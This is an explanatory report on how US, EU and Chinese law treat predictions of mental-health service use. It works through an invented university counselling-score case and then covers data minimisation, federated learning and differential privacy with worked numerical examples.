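In the United States, legal protection for a mental-health prediction depends mainly on who holds it, while in the European Union and China it depends more on what the prediction reveals. Technical safeguards can hide individuals in published figures or in a model's training data, usually with some loss of accuracy, but they don't control what an organisation does with a prediction it holds lawfully.

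An invented case shows how the laws differ. A university trains a model on past students' attendance, course-website logins and counselling visits. It uses the model to score all current students on how likely they are to need counselling, and staff phone those with the highest scores.

### HIPAA and American student records

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies only to health plans, clearinghouses (which process claims data) and most health-care providers, according to the health department (HHS, 2016), and to contractors that handle health data for them. It protects identifiable information about a person's past, present or future health, so it covers a hospital's estimate that a patient will have a crisis next month, but not the same estimate by an advertiser.

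HIPAA does not cover most behavioural data. The law firm Dickinson Wright notes that most third-party health apps fall outside the law. So do counselling forums and the general-purpose chatbots that people use on their own.

Even where HIPAA applies, a hospital can use its patients' records without their permission for treatment and for "health care operations", such as improving quality. Researchers need the patients' permission, a waiver from a review board, or data without identifiers. The standard way to remove identifiers is to delete 18 kinds of information, including all dates more precise than a year. Crisis models depend on that timing, but researchers can keep the dates in a "limited data set" if they sign an agreement on its use.

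HIPAA wouldn't apply to the university's model, because HIPAA excludes student records covered by the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA). FERPA limits what a university can disclose to outsiders without a student's consent. But staff with a "legitimate educational interest" can see records without consent, and the university decides what counts as such an interest.

FERPA does not count a campus therapist's notes as education records as long as only the people treating the student see them. If the university used these notes in a model run by its student-affairs office, they would become education records. Students could ask to see a stored score, but the university would not have to tell them the score existed or show that it was accurate. The Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that students cannot sue under FERPA.

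### The FTC and state laws

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects some of the data that HIPAA does not cover. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, such as breaking a promise of privacy, which was the basis of its case against BetterHelp. Its Health Breach Notification Rule also requires many health apps to tell users if they disclose users' data without permission. The FTC can also make a company delete what it built with the data. In a 2022 settlement, the weight-loss company WW had to destroy algorithms developed from data it had collected from children without their parents' consent.

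A company that openly describes its data sharing in a privacy policy is harder to accuse of deception, although the FTC can still argue that the sharing is unfair. The agency's main powers also cover only organisations run for profit, so it generally can't pursue a charity such as Crisis Text Line, or a public or non-profit university.

The *Washington My Health My Data Act* (Washington State Legislature, 2023) is stricter. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) explains that it covers data that identify someone as seeking health care, as well as health information that a company derives from other data, including by machine learning. The Act therefore covers a score for how likely someone is to look for a therapist, even if a company calculated it from shopping records. A company needs consent to collect such data unless the data are necessary to provide something the person asked for,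 and it needs a separate signed authorisation to sell them. According to the Washington State Attorney General, both the state and private individuals can enforce the Act.

The Act still wouldn't protect the students in the example. It excludes government agencies, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference works, and a state university would probably count as one. The Act covers private organisations, but Usercentrics, a privacy-software company, lists data governed by FERPA among the Act's exemptions. The students would have more protection if they signed up to a commercial wellbeing app themselves.

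Other states offer less. Nevada has a similar law but doesn't let individuals sue. California's general privacy law counts inferences about a person as personal information, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can ask to see the inferences a business has made about them. The California law doesn't generally cover public or non-profit universities either.

### Inferred health data in the European Union

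The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, applies to nearly every organisation that handles personal data, including universities and charities. Its definition of health data covers mental health, and its preamble mentions future health and the risk of disease. Organisations may not use health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, care by a professional bound to secrecy, or research under a law that provides safeguards.

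The definition does not explicitly mention inferences. The EU's Court of Justice has clarified this and related questions in several rulings:

| Ruling | Facts | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *OT* (August 2022) | Lithuania published declarations of interests that named people's partners | Data count as sensitive if someone can deduce a sensitive fact from them, such as sexual orientation |
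| *Meta Platforms* (July 2023) | Facebook collected data on its users' visits to other websites and apps | Such data can be sensitive whether or not the information they reveal is correct |
| *SCHUFA* (December 2023) | A German agency calculated credit scores for lenders | Calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it |
| *Lindenapotheke* (October 2024) | A German pharmacy sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon | Orders are health data even if it is only probable that the buyer will take the medicine |
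| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) | A phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check | The customer has a right to an understandable explanation, and a complex formula isn't enough |

None of these cases concerned a prediction of future service use, but the rulings make it very likely that a predicted need for counselling is health data, even when the prediction is wrong.

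In the Austrian ruling, the court suggested that an organisation could tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. SHAP values don't show this, so the organisation would have to query the model directly.

In the EU, the university would need an exception to the GDPR's ban on processing health data before it could score students. Consent is a weak basis because students depend on the university and may not feel free to refuse. The counselling centre has a better case than the administration, since its therapists are bound to secrecy and may be able to use the exception for preventive care. The university would also have to assess the risks beforehand, tell students about the scoring and use no more data than it needs. If staff looked at each case before phoning a student, the calls would probably not count as automated decisions, but a waiting list ordered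 by the scores might.

These rules may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, including to its definition of personal data.

### What the AI Act bans and what it calls high-risk

The EU's AI Act adds rules that depend on what a system is for. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* attributes the ban to the unequal power between institutions and their workers or students. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a system that monitors students' attention.

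The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. The law firm CMS notes that it doesn't apply to systems that infer emotions from written text. A university therefore can't analyse students' faces through their webcams to find out who is sad, but the ban wouldn't stop it from scanning their essays for signs of sadness. The GDPR would still apply to the essays.

High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples that help to classify uses of help-seeking predictions:

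| Use of a prediction | Status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Screening job applicants | High-risk |
| Pricing health or life insurance | High-risk |
| Deciding who is admitted to a university | High-risk |
| Emergency triage of patients | High-risk |
| Ranking a public service's waiting list for therapy | Probably high-risk, because the guidelines class prioritising home care this way |
| Finding people who need preventive care, with no effect on who gets access | Not high-risk |

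A system's classification stays the same even if a person makes the final decision. A provider can sometimes claim an exemption for minor tasks, such as sorting documents, but not if the system profiles people, and a model that scores individuals is profiling them.

The university's model would probably not be high-risk. The Act's four high-risk uses in education are admission, grading, choosing a student's level and detecting cheating in tests. If the counselling service counts as public health care, the phone calls resemble the example of finding people who need preventive care. But if the service gave students on the list earlier appointments, the model would affect access to care and could become high-risk.

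The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table. Systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as some medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed mainly because technical standards and national supervision were late. As of October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The European Commission's guidelines are still a draft.

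Systems already in use before these dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A health insurer could therefore introduce a scoring model in 2027 and keep using it unchanged without meeting the high-risk requirements, but the GDPR would still apply.

The amendments also allow organisations to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are not sufficient. Organisations may not pass the sensitive data on, and they must delete them once they have corrected the bias.

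### China's personal-information law

China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect on 1 November 2021, classes medical and health information as sensitive, meaning that its leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property. Organisations may use such data only for a specific purpose and when genuinely necessary, and must carry out an impact assessment first. If they rely on consent, they must ask for it separately. The law doesn't explicitly mention inferences about health, but a score showing that someone is likely to need therapy fits its description of sensitive information well.

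Liu and colleagues used posts from the counselling site One Psychology that end in January 2021, before the law took effect. A team that scraped such posts today could not rely on a general exception for academic research, because the law has none. The law allows reasonable use of information that people have made public themselves, unless they object, but it is unclear how far this covers sensitive posts. Anonymised information falls outside the law only if nobody can use it to identify a person. A dated post that gives the writer's age, job and marital problems might not meet that test.

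A Chinese university could ask each student for separate consent to the scoring. A public university might instead argue that it needs no consent because the law requires it to look after students' mental health. It would still have to do the impact assessment and tell students why it needs the data and how the scoring affects them. If a fully automated decision had a major effect on a student, the student could demand an explanation and refuse the decision.

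### Collecting less and publishing only totals

The simplest safeguard is not to collect data that add little to the prediction. The Birmingham crisis model ranked patients nearly as well with eight features as with 198, and a helpline needs only daily totals. A service that needs only eight features can delete the rest or never request them, so thieves can't steal them and staff can't use them for other purposes. Using fewer features usually makes the predictions somewhat less accurate. Leaving out ethnicity also makes it harder to check whether the model works equally well for every ethnic group.

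Publishing only totals protects people as long as nobody can use them to work out an individual's information. Suppose a university reports that 12 students on a course used counselling, and a second report shows that 11 home students on the same course did. If the course has one international student, anyone who compares the two reports knows that this student went. Withholding small numbers, as many organisations do to prevent this, wouldn't help here because neither 11 nor 12 is especially small. The university would have to check each new table against everything it has already published.

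### Training without pooling data

Several hospitals can train a model together without sending their records to one place. This is called federated learning, and usually works as follows:

1. A coordinator sends the same starting model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains it on its own patients and sends back only the changed weights.
3. The coordinator averages the weights, typically counting larger hospitals more heavily, and sends out the new model.
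4. The hospitals repeat the process until the model stops improving.

In federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own records and sends only the model's weights to a coordinator. This avoids creating one large database that a thief could steal, but the weights can still reveal something about the patients, especially at a small hospital. The hospitals can add random numbers to their weights that cancel out in the total, so that the coordinator learns only the sum. Even then, the final model may reveal information about its training data.

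Averaging also works badly when the hospitals differ. In Ren and colleagues' Boston study, ten more days in hospital were associated with 17% lower odds of readmission at one hospital and 14% higher odds at another. If a coordinator averaged these two weights equally, the shared model would predict about 3% lower odds, which is wrong for both hospitals. This problem is harder to find when nobody can look at all the records together.

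### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what anyone can learn about one person from published results. The publisher adds random noise, so that the results would be almost as likely without that person's data. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible results S, the publisher must ensure that:

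probability that the result from D is in S ≤ e^ε × probability that the result from D′ is in S

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. At an ε of 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a colleague has posted on a counselling site. The published results could raise those odds to at most 2.7 to 9, or a 23% chance.

For counts, a publisher can use Laplace noise, which consists of random positive and negative numbers. Their average size, ignoring the sign, equals a setting called the scale:

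scale = largest total change one person can make to the results / ε

Suppose the site publishes its number of posts per day and counts at most three posts from each user over the whole series. Removing one user then changes the daily counts by at most 3 in total. Adding Laplace noise with a scale of 3 / 1 = 3 to each count therefore protects the whole series at an ε of 1, and it moves each count up or down by 3 on average.

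Forecasts would still be usable with this noise. Prophet's forecasts for One Psychology, which averaged about 30 posts a day, were off by about 6 posts on average. Even if all the noise carried over into the forecast, the average error would rise only to about 7, because independent errors partly cancel out. The increase would probably be smaller, since Prophet fits its trend and weekly pattern to years of data, which averages out much of the noise.

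This result depends on the limit of three posts. Without it, someone who posted every day for a year could change 365 counts, and the same protection would require a scale of 365. But the limit makes the counts too low if many people post more than three times, and the site has to recognise returning users to apply it. Protection weakens with each new release. If the site published a new series every year and allowed each user another three posts, someone who used the full allowance for five years would have a total ε of 5, which would raise the factor from 2.7 to about 148.

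The same noise would make daily figures for small groups useless. If the site split its 30 daily posts into 60 groups by region and type of problem, each group would average half a post a day, and the noise would be six times as large as the count. Yearly totals would work much better, because a group with half a post a day has about 180 a year, and a shift of 3 hardly matters. But they would no longer show when during the year demand rises.

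Researchers can also add noise while training a model, which limits what it reveals about the people in its training data. This matters if all of them have had a psychiatric crisis, because knowing that someone is in the data would then reveal the crisis. The noise tends to reduce accuracy most for small groups, because hiding one person in a group of 20 means hiding a twentieth of the evidence about that group. It can't hide the person being scored, because the score is meant to single that person out.

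### What a lawful holder can still do

Technical safeguards mainly protect data from people who shouldn't have it. They don't stop an organisation that holds the data lawfully from using a prediction against the person it describes. Suppose one university publishes a differentially private model showing that students who stop logging in to their course website often need counselling. Another university could apply the model to its own students and refuse housing to those with high scores. Differential privacy would still have worked as intended, because it protects only the people in the training data. Federated learning wouldn't help either, because the finished model could be used to exclude people as easily as to find those who need support.

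Some laws limit how organisations can use predictions about people's mental health. Under the GDPR, an organisation that collects data for one purpose generally can't reuse them for an incompatible one, so a European university would struggle to justify using students' welfare scores to allocate housing. The Americans with Disabilities Act generally prohibits employers from rejecting qualified applicants because they have a mental disorder, or because the employer believes they do. Most American health insurers can't charge people more because of their health, but life insurers can. The EU's AI Act will classify using predictions to hire people or price insurance as high-risk but won't ban it, so employers and insurers that meet the Act's requirements may do so if other laws allow it.

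All these laws are hard to enforce when people don't know they have been scored. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection, and a student who doesn't get a room may assume there weren't enough rooms. Regulators can investigate, but they usually do so only after someone complains or a journalist reports the practice.

The university in the example could reduce the risk by keeping the scores within the counselling centre, recording who looks at them and deleting them at the end of term. Before deleting them, it should count how many of the students it phoned came to counselling and how many of the others came without a call. It could then check the model's accuracy without keeping a list of names.
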